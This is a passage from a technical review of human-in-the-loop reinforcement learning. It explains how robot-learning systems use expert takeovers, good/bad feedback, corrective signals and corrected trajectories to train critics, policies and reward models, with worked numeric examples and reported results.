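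They train a second critic, separate from the main one, on successful demonstrations and on takeovers that the human continued until the task was done. It also learns from attempts that ended in a state the human marked as unrecoverable. A reference policy, trained only on the successes, supplies a reference action for every state. Let I(s) be the second critic's value for this action and B(s) the main critic's. Leaving out the averaging over several critics and time horizons, the floor adds the loss

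max(0, I(s) − B(s))²

This is positive only when the main critic's estimate is below the reference. It doesn't penalize higher estimates, so the robot's own experience can still raise the value above what the human achieved.

The ranking loss is

max(0, c + A(s, agent's action))

where A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − B(s) is how much better action a is than the reference action, and c is the cost the task reward charges for each time step. If c is 0.01 and the critic puts the agent's action 0.02 above the reference, the loss is 0.03. It reaches 0 when the agent's action is rated at least 0.01 below, as if it wasted one step.

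ReF-HIL applies this loss to up to ten of the robot's steps before each takeover, because the reference policy supplies an action for comparison even when the expert did nothing. In the plug example, the loss would cover all six of the robot's steps, including the three good ones. It would lower the value of a good action that differed from the reference action, but not of one identical to it, since the loss cannot push an action's value below itself.

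The system also restricts the robot to actions close to those humans have taken in similar states. It gives any action outside this range a lower value than the reference action. The robot follows the critic within the range and is not penalised for departing from the human's choice.

Luo, Wang and colleagues trained a real robot arm on five tasks, starting with 20 demonstrations per task. They tested the final policies without human help, in 60 trials per task.

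| Task | ReF-HIL | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 100% | 87% | 17% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 100% | 77% | 2% |
| Fitting a gear | 95% | 38% | 7% |
| Picking up and inserting a plug | 92% | 5% | 0% |
| Routing a cable with two branches | 95% | 5% | 0% |

ReF-HIL first reached 90 percent success after 18 to 63 minutes of training, depending on the task. HIL-SERL's developers usually trained it for longer, which may explain part of its collapse here. The trials for each task also do not come from independent training runs, so the table doesn't show how much the outcome varies between runs.

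Removing the floor and the ranking together cut success on the cable task from 95 to 47 percent. Luo, Wang and colleagues did not remove them one at a time, but the critic's errors suggest that the floor mattered more. After about five minutes of training, they compared the critic's estimates with the actual return along one successful cable attempt. The average error was 0.14 with both components and 0.65 without them, mainly because the critic trained without them undervalued the early steps. The fence helped less consistently. It improved results on four tasks, but on the gear task the robot succeeded every time without it and took about half as many steps as with it.

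### Storing the rejected action with its own reward

Peng and colleagues could not give the replaced action a reward because they did not know where it would have led. In a power grid, a simulator can predict this. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026) describes an agent trained to switch capacitors and control batteries in a simulated 13-node network, where voltages must stay within 5 percent of their nominal value. Before each action takes effect, a power-flow calculation predicts the resulting voltages. If any is out of range, the system replaces the action with a corrected one. The corrections come from a program that imitates a grid operator, and no person took part.

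The system stores both actions, each with its own next state. The corrected action keeps its ordinary reward, and the rejected one receives

min(r_agent − p − w × v, r_corrected − Δ)

Here r_agent and r_corrected are the rewards for the two actions, p is a fixed penalty for needing a correction, v is the severity of the voltage violation, w is its weight, and Δ is the minimum gap.

The second term matters when an unsafe action has a low operating cost. Rewards in this task are negative operating costs. Suppose the rejected action would have earned −0.2, the corrected one earns −0.5, and the penalties total 0.2. The first term is then −0.4, which is still higher than the correction's reward. With a gap of 0.3, the second term is −0.8, and the system stores that instead. The gap applies only to the immediate reward, so the rejected action can still have a higher total value than the correction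 if it leads to a state from which the agent expects much higher rewards later.

Akter and Nazaripouya tested the finished policy with corrections turned off, over 50 episodes of 24 control decisions each. It caused no voltage violations, whereas the same learning algorithm without guidance left 0.41 percent of voltage readings out of range. The guided policy also had 18 percent lower power losses. The paired rewards' contribution is unclear because the system also trains the policy to copy the corrected actions. A robot arm usually has no such simulator to show what would have happened if the operator had not stepped in.

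### Giving the expert's steps a bonus

Q-OIL, which Teegavarapu and colleagues based on their study of human supervisors, adds a positive reward b to the task reward at every expert-controlled step, an idea that Peng and colleagues had rejected. The bonus is meant to guide exploration by encouraging the robot to try what the expert did. The robot should then keep or drop that behavior based on the task reward.

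With a single critic, the bonus would also raise the value of the mistake that led the expert to intervene. Suppose that b = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 in the plug example, and that the policy has learned to choose the expert's action at step 7. The bonus at that step adds 0.45 to the value of the robot's action at step 6, 0.41 at step 5 and 0.36 at step 4. The expert also controls steps 8 to 10, and the bonuses from all four steps add 1.25 to the value of the mistake at step 4. The success reward adds only 0.53. The mistake would therefore be worth 1.78, more than three times as much as inserting the plug unaided by step 10.

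Q-OIL trains two critics to prevent this:

task critic: y = r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic: y = r + bonus + γQ_task(s′, a′)

The policy maximises the optimistic critic, but both targets take the value of the next state from the task critic, which is trained without the bonus. In the example, the optimistic value of the expert's action at step 7 is 0.5 + 0.73 = 1.23. At step 6 there is no bonus, and the target is 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.66, the same as under HIL-SERL. The bonus therefore raises the optimistic value of the expert's action at the takeover but not the targets for the steps before it. Some of the bonus can still spread to similar situations, because a neural network that raises its estimate for one situation also raises it for similar ones.

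The bonus has less influence as training goes on, because the expert takes over less often and expert-controlled steps make up a smaller share of the replay buffer. Q-OIL also includes a weak imitation term that pulls the policy towards the expert's actions.

Teegavarapu and colleagues had human supervisors test six methods, including Q-OIL with and without its imitation term. Four participants each trained a simulated robot with every method on two tasks, lifting a block and moving a can, for a total of 48 runs. Q-OIL learned fastest and needed fewer takeovers than the baselines. HG-DAgger made some progress, while HIL-SERL failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. The ranking applies to these short training periods. On a real arm with one supervisor, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percent higher than the baselines' across three tasks.

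The clearest test of the bonus used a two-armed robot. A vision-language-action model, which is a large pretrained network, turned camera images and a written instruction into movements, and Q-OIL trained a smaller policy to adjust them. The baseline was the same method with b = 0, so only the bonus differed.

| Task | Measure | With bonus | Without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack | Success | 50% | 0% |
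| | Training steps under human control | 18% | 25% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker | Success | 70% | 30% |
| | Training steps under human control | 11% | 24% |

Both versions learned the first half of each task, picking up the bottle or handing over the tube, but they differed on the harder second half. The coffee result comes from only 10 test episodes per method, and the bottle result from 30.

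In simulation with an artificial supervisor, Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the bonus b from 0.01 to 0.5. The success rate declined as the bonus grew with one critic but remained stable with two. They also trained both versions to cross a 20-by-20 grid and plotted the values. The single critic spread the bonus to every square the agent had visited, and the resulting policy got stuck before reaching the goal.

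### Penalties before a takeover, rewards after it

The takeover penalty and the bonus come from the same event, but they don't conflict because they apply to different actions. The penalty lowers the value of what the robot did at step 6, and the bonus raises the value of what the expert did from step 7 on. A policy compares only actions available in the same state, so it can learn to avoid the robot's action and adopt the expert's.

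Any conflict between the penalty and the bonuses arises from bootstrapping, which carries value only from later steps to earlier ones. A penalty at step 6 therefore cannot affect the value of the expert's later actions, but a bonus at step 7 can affect the value of the action at step 6. In a single critic, the four bonuses of 0.5 add 1.55 to the value of the robot's last action before the takeover, which more than cancels a penalty of 1. With Q-OIL's two critics, none of the bonus reaches that action, so the penalty keeps its full effect.

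ReF-HIL's ranking lowers the values of the robot's actions before a takeover, while its floor supports the value of the human's actions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) connect the two more directly with PACT, the method in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. If the critic assigns a higher value to the robot's action at the takeover than to the expert's, PACT subtracts the difference from the targets of the suspect steps before the takeover. PACT averaged 82.5 percent success on five tasks, compared with 58 percent for HIL-SERL.

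### Labelling actions as good or bad

The methods described so far use the expert's action to adjust a critic, a policy or both. The company Physical Intelligence instead gives the policy an extra input that marks each recorded action as good or bad. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model this way on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert takeovers. They chose this approach partly because many reinforcement learning algorithms need the probability of an action, which is hard to get from the process their model uses to generate movements.

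The labels come from a value network that predicts how many steps remain until the task is complete. It learns from how recorded attempts actually ended, without bootstrapping. The advantage of an action compares this prediction before and after:

A = rewards over the next N steps + V(state N steps later) − V(state now)

The same calculation gives the robot's mistake a negative advantage and the expert's recovery a positive one. If each step has a reward of −1, V is minus the number of steps remaining. Suppose the network predicts 7 more steps at step 4 of the plug example, and 9 more at step 7, when the plug is misaligned. The advantage over these three steps is −3 − 9 + 7 = −5. The expert then takes over, and three steps later only one step remains, so the advantage is −3 − 1 + 9 = +5.

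The system reduces each advantage to a "good" or "bad" label and trains the policy to predict the recorded actions given their labels. It keeps all the actions, and the bad ones serve as examples of what the "bad" label means. When the robot works on its own, it receives the "good" label and produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

In an invented state with ten recorded actions, six go left, two of them labelled good, and four go right, three of them labelled good. Plain imitation would go right 40 percent of the time. Among the five good actions, three go right, so the policy with the "good" label does so 60 percent of the time. Amin and colleagues give a general formula with an exponent β that strengthens this shift:

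new policy ∝ old policy × (old policy given "good" / old policy)^β

At β = 1, the result is the policy conditioned on "good". At β = 2, the robot in the example would go right 77 percent of the time. If actions with a higher advantage are more likely to count as good, the new policy is in theory at least as good as the mixture of behaviour in the data.

The advantage is only as accurate as the value network, which may misjudge an expert's correction. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts the method to humanoid robots in shops, avoids this risk by labelling all human corrections as good, whatever their estimated advantage. This prevents errors in the estimate from marking useful corrections as bad, but clumsy corrections are labelled as good too. Corrections can also distort the labels of the robot's own actions. If experts regularly save attempts that are going wrong, the value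 network learns that such situations tend to end well, so it underestimates how harmful the mistakes that cause them would be without a supervisor.

Amin and colleagues report that training on the robot's own experience and corrections more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso nonstop for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These results reflect the whole training process. Corrections were optional and the robot also learned from its own successes and failures, so the results do not measure what the labels on the corrections contributed.

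## Converting live praise and criticism

A person who can't control a robot, or doesn't know the best action, can still watch it and press one key for "good" and another for "bad". The key press doesn't include an alternative action, so the training system needs a rule for interpreting it. It could be treated as a reward to predict, a comparison with how the agent usually behaves, or a judgement of whether the action was right. The same praise can strengthen a behaviour under one interpretation and weaken it under another.

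### Predicting the trainer's signal

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treated the signal as something to predict. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), uses no task reward. It turns each key press into a number h, such as +1 or −1, and fits a model Ĥ(s, a) of the number the trainer would give for action a in state s. After each signal, the system calculates the error

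h − Ĥ(s, a)

and moves the prediction a small step towards h. The agent always chooses the action with the highest prediction.

TAMER does not add up future feedback, because an attentive trainer has already considered where an action leads. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) points out that this is equivalent to setting γ = 0 in the critic's target y = r + γQ(s′, a′), which leaves only the trainer's signal. If the expert in the plug example pressed "bad" for step 6, only the prediction for that action would fall, because there is no bootstrapping to carry the criticism back to the mistake at step 4. TAMER therefore needs a trainer who recognises the mistake as it happens.

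The agent chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback instead of trying actions at random. It repeats that action until criticism lowers the prediction below that of another action. Knox and Stone found that this produced enough exploration for their tasks, although it can fail if the trainer doesn't know that a better action exists.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared 66 lines on average. A conventional agent that Knox and Stone built for comparison cleared about 30 after hundreds of games. However, the best automatic methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

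### Learning from screen images

TAMER's original model was linear and relied on features that engineers had chosen for each task. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced it with a deep neural network that learns from screen images. For each signal h and each recent step, training reduces

w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where w is the probability that the trainer meant this step, given an assumed delay of 0.2 to 4 seconds. If w is 0.1 and the model predicts 0.4 for a step when the trainer gives +1, the loss is 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036.

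A deep network normally needs far more data than one person can supply. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained part of their network in advance, on images from random play, to compress the two latest screens from 51,200 numbers to 100. During the session, only a small network that took those 100 numbers as input had to learn from the trainer.

They also added a feedback replay buffer, which stores every signal together with the steps it might refer to. The trainer gave a signal about once every 25 steps. The system updated the model immediately after each signal and also every ten steps with examples from the buffer. A 15-minute session produced roughly 1,000 signals, and the system could use each many times.

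Nine people tested Deep TAMER on the Atari game Bowling, in which several deep reinforcement learning methods had scored 35 to 70 out of 270 after days of training. Each person played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after seven minutes and a professional game tester after 15 minutes. All nine agents at least matched their trainer's score, and six beat it. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images in the same time.

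The result shows that people can teach a skill they don't have. But Bowling suits a method that doesn't account for later consequences, because the trainer sees the outcome of each throw within seconds. Warnell and colleagues tested no other game. According to Poole and Lee, Deep TAMER later did less well in Minecraft, a three-dimensional game.

### Why the same action earns praise and then criticism

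TAMER assumes the trainer has a fixed opinion of each action in each state. Knox and Stone already suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, but had not tested this.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), online volunteers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. They rated every step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats), but the dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds, it took the forbidden route, a permitted detour or the best route, depending on the group. In the third round, it took the detour for every group.

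| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Median rating for the first step of the detour | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden route | +24 | +9.8 |
| Detour | −23.5 | −18.3 |
| Best route | −18 | −10.8 |

The volunteers tended to praise the step if it was an improvement and criticise it otherwise. All three groups rated the same action in the same place, so a model that assigns it one fixed value cannot match all their ratings. If a single trainer's agent improved, such a model would first learn that the detour is good and then have to unlearn it.

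Praise that shrinks as the agent improves can do more damage. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a small wheeled robot meant to stand still when it saw a ball and drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stand still with many rapid rewards, which TAMER added up to a large number, and then taught it to drive forward. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stood still, but it drove off after the trainer gave it a single reward, which was much smaller than the earlier total.

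Suppose the model predicts 5 for standing still and 3 for driving forward. The trainer then gives a single reward of 1 for standing still, meaning "still good", but TAMER treats it as a lower score than before and lowers the prediction for standing still towards 1. Once that prediction falls below 3, the robot drives forward instead.

### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that a trainer's signal is closer to an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's current habit:

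A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the return the agent can expect in state s if it behaves as usual. Suppose three actions are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. While the agent habitually chooses the worst, the middle action has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3. Once it has learned to choose the best, that advantage is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. This reproduces the change from praise to criticism in the dog experiment. It also explains why trainers praise less over time, since an action that has become a habit has an advantage of 0.

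Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the signal f to change the policy directly:

change in θ = α × f × ∇log π(s, a)

Here θ is the policy's adjustable weights, α is the learning rate, π(s, a) is the probability of the chosen action, and ∇ gives the direction to change the weights to make that action more likely. Praise increases the probability and criticism reduces it. If a standard softmax policy starts with two equally likely actions and α = 1, one signal of +1 raises the probability of the chosen action from 50 to 73 percent, and a second raises it to 82 percent. A single −1 would instead lower it from 50 to 27 percent.

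COACH has no critic because the trainer's feedback replaces it. If the trainer's signals equal the true advantages on average, the rule increases the expected return until it reaches a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve. A real trainer has to estimate the agent's usual behavior by watching it, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

On the wheeled robot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones, such as following a ball, but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts, including driving back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. After learning about the cylinder, the TAMER robot forgot some of what it had learned about the ball. But the comparison favoured COACH, because the trainer was one of its designers and used the teaching strategies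 it was meant to support.

Old feedback is harder to reuse under this reading, because the trainer judged each action against the agent's behaviour at the time, which may since have changed. Deep COACH, a later version by Arumugam and colleagues, stores stretches of behaviour with their feedback in a buffer. According to Poole and Lee, it scales each update by the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when the agent took it. This corrects for changes in how often the agent chooses the action, but not for any change in how the trainer would judge it. Deep COACH still learned its Minecraft tasks better than Deep TAMER or the original COACH.

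### Feedback as a label

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, avoided rewards and advantages altogether. They treat each signal as a statement that the action was right or wrong, from a trainer who is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action in a given state, the probability that the action is right is

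C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

For two net approvals from a trainer who is 80 percent reliable, this gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94 percent. One net approval gives 80 percent, and two net criticisms give 6 percent. At 55 percent reliability, reaching 94 percent requires 14 net approvals, and at 50 percent the labels contain no information.

This formula assumes that, before any labels, an action is as likely to be right as wrong. If the agent has four actions and exactly one is right, Griffith and colleagues use a version that also counts the labels on the other actions. Two approvals for one action and no labels on the rest then give that action an 84 percent probability of being right, because it started at 25 percent.

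The agent also learns from a task reward, which it uses to estimate each action's chance of being best. The Advise algorithm multiplies these probabilities by the ones derived from the trainer's feedback and rescales the results to add up to 1, so no one has to choose a reward value for praise. Suppose the agent's experience gives action A a 30 percent chance of being best and action B 70 percent, while two approvals of A from the trainer give A 94 percent and B 6 percent. The products are 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.28 for A and 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.04 for B, so the agent chooses A 87 percent of the time. If later experience makes the agent almost certain that B is better, it can favour B despite the trainer's approval of A.

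Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated trainer on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They measured the total reward over 300 games on a scale where 0 is the reward of the agent without feedback and 1 is the maximum.

| Trainer | Game | Advise | Feedback added to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every action, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.11 |
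| Labels a tenth of all actions, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Labels half of all actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Labels every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.00 |

When the labels were barely better than chance, Advise did about as well as the agent without feedback. It had been given the trainer's reliability, so it put little weight on each label. Adding the same labels to the reward made the Pac-Man agent do clearly worse than it did without feedback. Rare but correct labels still helped, since an agent on a small grid keeps returning to states that already have labels. A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so it would need a network to apply labels from one situation to similar ones.

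The formula also assumes that the trainer's errors are independent and that the trainer's standards stay fixed. Someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again, and counting both labels as independent evidence makes the agent too confident. The dog experiment casts doubt on the assumption of fixed standards. A trainer might approve the detour five times while the dog is bad and criticise it three times after the dog has improved. The net count is still two approvals, so at C = 0.8 the formula gives a 94 percent probability that the detour is correct, even though the trainer now rejects it.

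Even so, the method worked with labels from real people. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, 2015) asked 26 volunteers to judge videos of Pac-Man and gave the labels to a learning agent, with C set to 0.7. On one board, the agent averaged 462 points over 1,000 games, compared with 444 with labels from a simulated expert and 426 without labels. On the other board, the scores were 413, 372 and 354 respectively. The simulated expert had only one winning strategy and criticised every departure from it, while the volunteers accepted several strategies.

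### Saying which way to change the action

A trainer who says "bad" can tell a driving agent that its steering was wrong, but not whether it should have turned more or less. In *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies Based on Deep Neural Networks*, Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2020) let the trainer supply that direction. Their method is called Deep COACH, or D-COACH, where COACH stands for "COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans". It is unrelated to the COACH of MacGlashan and colleagues or its successor, also called Deep COACH.

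For each part of the action, such as steering or braking, the trainer's signal h is +1 for more, −1 for less or 0 for no correction. The system then creates a training target:

target = action taken + h × e

where e is a fixed step size. If the steering value was 0.2, the trainer asks for less and e is 0.5, the target is −0.3. The policy trains to output this target in that state, so D-COACH needs neither a reward nor a critic. The trainer doesn't have to know the right steering angle, only on which side of the current one it lies.

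D-COACH also replays past corrections from a buffer. In tests with simulated trainers, an agent with a buffer learned more when 20 percent of the corrections were wrong than an agent without one did when all of them were right. Old corrections can mislead the agent because each target was set a step away from the policy's action at the time, which the policy may no longer take. In the racing task, the buffer held at most 1,000 corrections, which limited how old they could get.

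In a simulated racing game with images as input, an experienced trainer taught the car for about 75 minutes. The car then averaged 903 points, above the 900 at which the game counts as solved. Published scores for standard deep reinforcement learning methods ranged from 343 to 652, and the best specialised method reached 906. A small real robot also learned to stay on a track from its camera images. D-COACH suits actions that people can describe as more or less of something, which excludes many button presses in games.

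### What silence means

Trainers don't comment on every action, so each method also needs a rule for the moments when they press nothing.

| Method | Effect of silence | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER and Deep TAMER | No update | The trainer may be distracted or have finished |
| Ordinary reward, with 0 for silence | Pulls earlier praise or criticism back towards 0 | The action was neutral |
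| COACH | No change to the policy | The action was about as good as the agent's habit |
| Policy shaping (Advise) | The count stays the same | Silence contains no information |
| D-COACH | No new target | The trainer suggests no correction |

Counting silence as a reward of 0 is risky because trainers stop praising behavior the agent has mastered. The agent would then gradually lose its incentive to repeat it.

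Ignoring a trainer's silence is safer than interpreting it, but it discards information. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) classified 227 trainers by when they responded. The largest group, 125 trainers, usually rewarded correct actions but stayed silent after wrong ones, so their silence was mild criticism. Another 93 usually responded to both. Only six usually punished errors and stayed silent after correct actions, and three rarely responded at all.

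Their algorithm, SABL, calculates how likely silence is in each case:

P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, and stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action they consider right and μ₋ after one they consider wrong. For a trainer who mostly gives praise, with ε = 0.1, μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9, the probability of silence is 18 percent after a right action and 82 percent after a wrong one. If the action had a 50 percent chance of being right, silence lowers that chance to 18 percent. When μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence doesn't change the probability that the action was right.

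I-SABL, an extended version of SABL, infers the trainer's habits from actions already known to be right or wrong. Loftin and colleagues compared the two algorithms in a simple game where people, most of whom had trained dogs, taught a virtual dog to chase rats. I-SABL learned the task perfectly in 50 percent of sessions. SABL, which assumed that trainers respond equally often to right and wrong actions, did so in 23 percent.

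Cederborg and colleagues found that a Pac-Man agent learned best when it counted volunteers' silence as approval, even when the volunteers had been told that it would count silence as criticism. The volunteers were silent 30 percent of the time. But they were judging videos of the experimenters playing, and most of the experimenters' moves were better than random ones. Labelling every move "good" also worked better than labelling every move "bad", so the advantage may have come from the quality of the play rather than from what the volunteers meant by silence.

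The two results are compatible, because the meaning of silence depends on the trainer's habits, how often the agent is right, and the type of correction. Korkmaz and Bıyık's reading of silence as mild approval makes sense for takeovers, which take effort and which people use to stop bad behaviour, but less sense for a "good" button that people press whenever they are pleased.

### What recent work has kept

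According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main theoretical lesson of these methods is that human feedback is not an ordinary reward. The paper classifies TAMER and Deep TAMER as replacements for the task reward, and policy shaping and COACH as guidance that acts on the policy or its updates.

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) cites evidence that using live scores directly as a frequent reward can nonetheless improve performance on difficult visual tasks. It builds on GUIDE, which also fits a model to the trainer's scores, much as TAMER does, so that training can continue after the person leaves. Because people's criteria drift, *Pref-GUIDE* converts the scores into comparisons between moments within a short time window and trains the model on those. A 6 from the start of a session then doesn't have to mean the same as a 6 from the end. This addresses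 the problem that MacGlashan and colleagues found without assuming, as they do, that a score equals an advantage.

The human effort required is still an objection to learning only from praise and criticism. *CueLearner* (2025) notes that methods such as TAMER can need many human annotations to estimate a clear and robust reward. Researchers increasingly combine different signals instead. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of research on robot hands, reports promising results from using corrections and ratings together. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) describes methods that add implicit approval and ask the person for help when the agent is uncertain.

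Some systems also use the advantage without live feedback from a person. In Amin and colleagues' system, for example, a value network calculates it. The network can label every step, which would tire a person, and its standard changes only when engineers retrain it. COACH relies on a person's judgement in the moment, which can include things no one recorded, such as whether the robot's movement looked dangerous.

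## Learning a reward model from corrected behaviour

A correction often leaves two versions of the same behaviour, such as a draft and the edited text, or the path a robot planned and the path it took after the expert pushed it. The expert presumably prefers the second version, because they chose to change the first. A training system can collect many such pairs and fit a reward model to them. The model can then score behaviour that no one has corrected.

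### From a correction to a comparison

Let R(A) be the reward model's score for the corrected version and R(B) its score for the original. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, converts the difference into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

For each pair, training reduces

loss = −log P(corrected version preferred)

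| R(corrected) − R(original) | Probability that a person prefers the correction | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

Each training step raises the score of the corrected version and lowers that of the original, weighted by one minus the model's probability that the corrected version is better. The weight is 0.73 if the original scores 1 point higher, but only 0.12 if the corrected version scores 2 points higher.

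The reward model can be any network that outputs a single number. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a common design for text in which a large language model processes the prompt and the answer, and an extra layer converts its internal state at the end of the answer into a score. ICoPro and ReF-HIL use similar ranking losses inside the critic, whereas a reward model supplies the reward that a critic learns from.

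Comparisons also focus training on what the expert changed. Most edits leave much of the text unchanged, so a model that imitates edited answers can do fairly well by copying the draft. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) noticed this in a model they had trained on human edits of chatbot answers. So they built a second dataset of comparisons, in which a good edit is preferred to either an unchanged copy or an edit that ignored the reviewers' feedback.

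### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Adding a constant to all of the reward model's scores doesn't change the differences between them, so scores of 3 and 1 fit the data exactly as well as 8 and 6, or −1 and −3. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, but a learning agent behaves differently depending on whether a step earns a reward or a penalty.

Suppose the model scores single steps and has learned from stretches of equal length. A robot can insert a plug in 10 steps that score 0.3 each, or hesitate for 20 steps that score 0.2 each. Without discounting, the totals are 3 and 4, so the robot learns to hesitate. Subtracting 0.5 from every score changes the totals to −2 and −6, so the robot learns to finish. Subtracting too much is risky, because an agent that can end an attempt early, for instance by dropping the plug, may do so to avoid further penalties.

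Engineers can fix the zero point by subtracting the average score of a reference behaviour, such as the expert's recordings. Behaviour that scores below this average then receives a penalty. The zero point matters less for a chatbot that receives one score per answer, since adding a constant raises the scores of all its possible answers equally. However, scores for different prompts may still have different zero points, because comparing two emails to the same customer doesn't show whether either is better than a summary of a report.

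The scale of the scores is also uncertain. If people choose A over B 73 percent of the time, the best-fitting difference between their scores is 1. But in correction data the corrected version is always the preferred one, so the loss can keep falling as the scores move further apart. They usually stop separating because of a limit on the network's weights, an early end to training, or other corrections that push the scores in the opposite direction. The scale matters when a system adds the score to a task reward.

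### Pushing a robot arm

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) had a robot arm learn a reward from a person's pushes. The arm carried a cup past the person, who could push the arm if it held the cup too high or passed over a laptop. Under conventional control, an arm yields to a push and then returns to its planned path, so the person has to keep pushing.

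They wrote the reward for a path as a weighted sum:

R(path) = θ₁Φ₁(path) + θ₂Φ₂(path) + …

Each Φ adds up one feature along the path, such as closeness to the table, and θ is that feature's weight. The person knows the right weights, while the robot starts with wrong ones. During a push, the robot repeats three steps:

1. It bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, as an estimate of the path the person wants.
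2. It changes each weight according to the difference between the two paths: new θ = old θ + α × (Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)).
3. It plans the rest of the movement with the new weights.

If the push raises total closeness to the table from 4 to 6 and α is 0.1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.2, and the robot keeps the cup lower after the person lets go.

Bajcsy and colleagues derived this rule from a model of the person in which the probability of a corrected path grows exponentially with its reward and shrinks with the effort of pushing the arm there. With only two possible paths and no effort term, this model is the Bradley-Terry formula. Training a weighted sum with the Bradley-Terry loss would move the weights in the same direction, but by less when the model already prefers the corrected path, whereas the robot's rule always applies the full difference.

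Ten people tested the arm on three tasks: keeping the cup upright, carrying it closer to the table and avoiding the laptop. When the robot learned from their pushes, they used less force, touched it for less time and got it closer to the desired behaviour than under conventional control. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of the task at 5.1, compared with 1.7 under conventional control, but they did not find it more predictable. The test was fairly easy for the robot because the experimenters chose the objective and showed it to the participants, and the reward had only two features, speed and the one that needed correcting.

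### One feature at a time

With more features, a push can teach the robot things the person didn't intend. Suppose someone pushes the cup towards the table and accidentally tilts it. Closeness to the table rises by 2 and uprightness falls by 0.5. With α = 0.1, the rule adds 0.2 to the weight on closeness, as intended, but also takes 0.05 off the weight on uprightness. The robot is now penalised less for tilting the cup and risking a spill, and the person has to correct that too.

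*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) limits this by updating only the weight of the feature most closely related to the correction. In the example, the weight on closeness would change and the weight on uprightness would stay the same. Members of the group introduced the idea in a 2018 paper, whose abstract appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018). People in their user study taught the robot better when it learned one feature at a time. The restriction assumes that each push has one purpose, so someone who wants the cup both lower and more upright may have to push twice.

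Losey and colleagues point out that by learning weights instead of memorising the corrected path, a robot can apply a correction elsewhere. If someone pushes it closer to one table, it will also move closer to a second one.

Several pushes in a row are harder to interpret. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) criticises earlier methods for treating each push as an independent event. Suppose a person pushes the arm away from a laptop, which also lifts the cup, and then pushes the cup back to its original height. The second push looks like a request for a lower path if it is interpreted alone, but the two pushes together show that the person only wanted to avoid the laptop.

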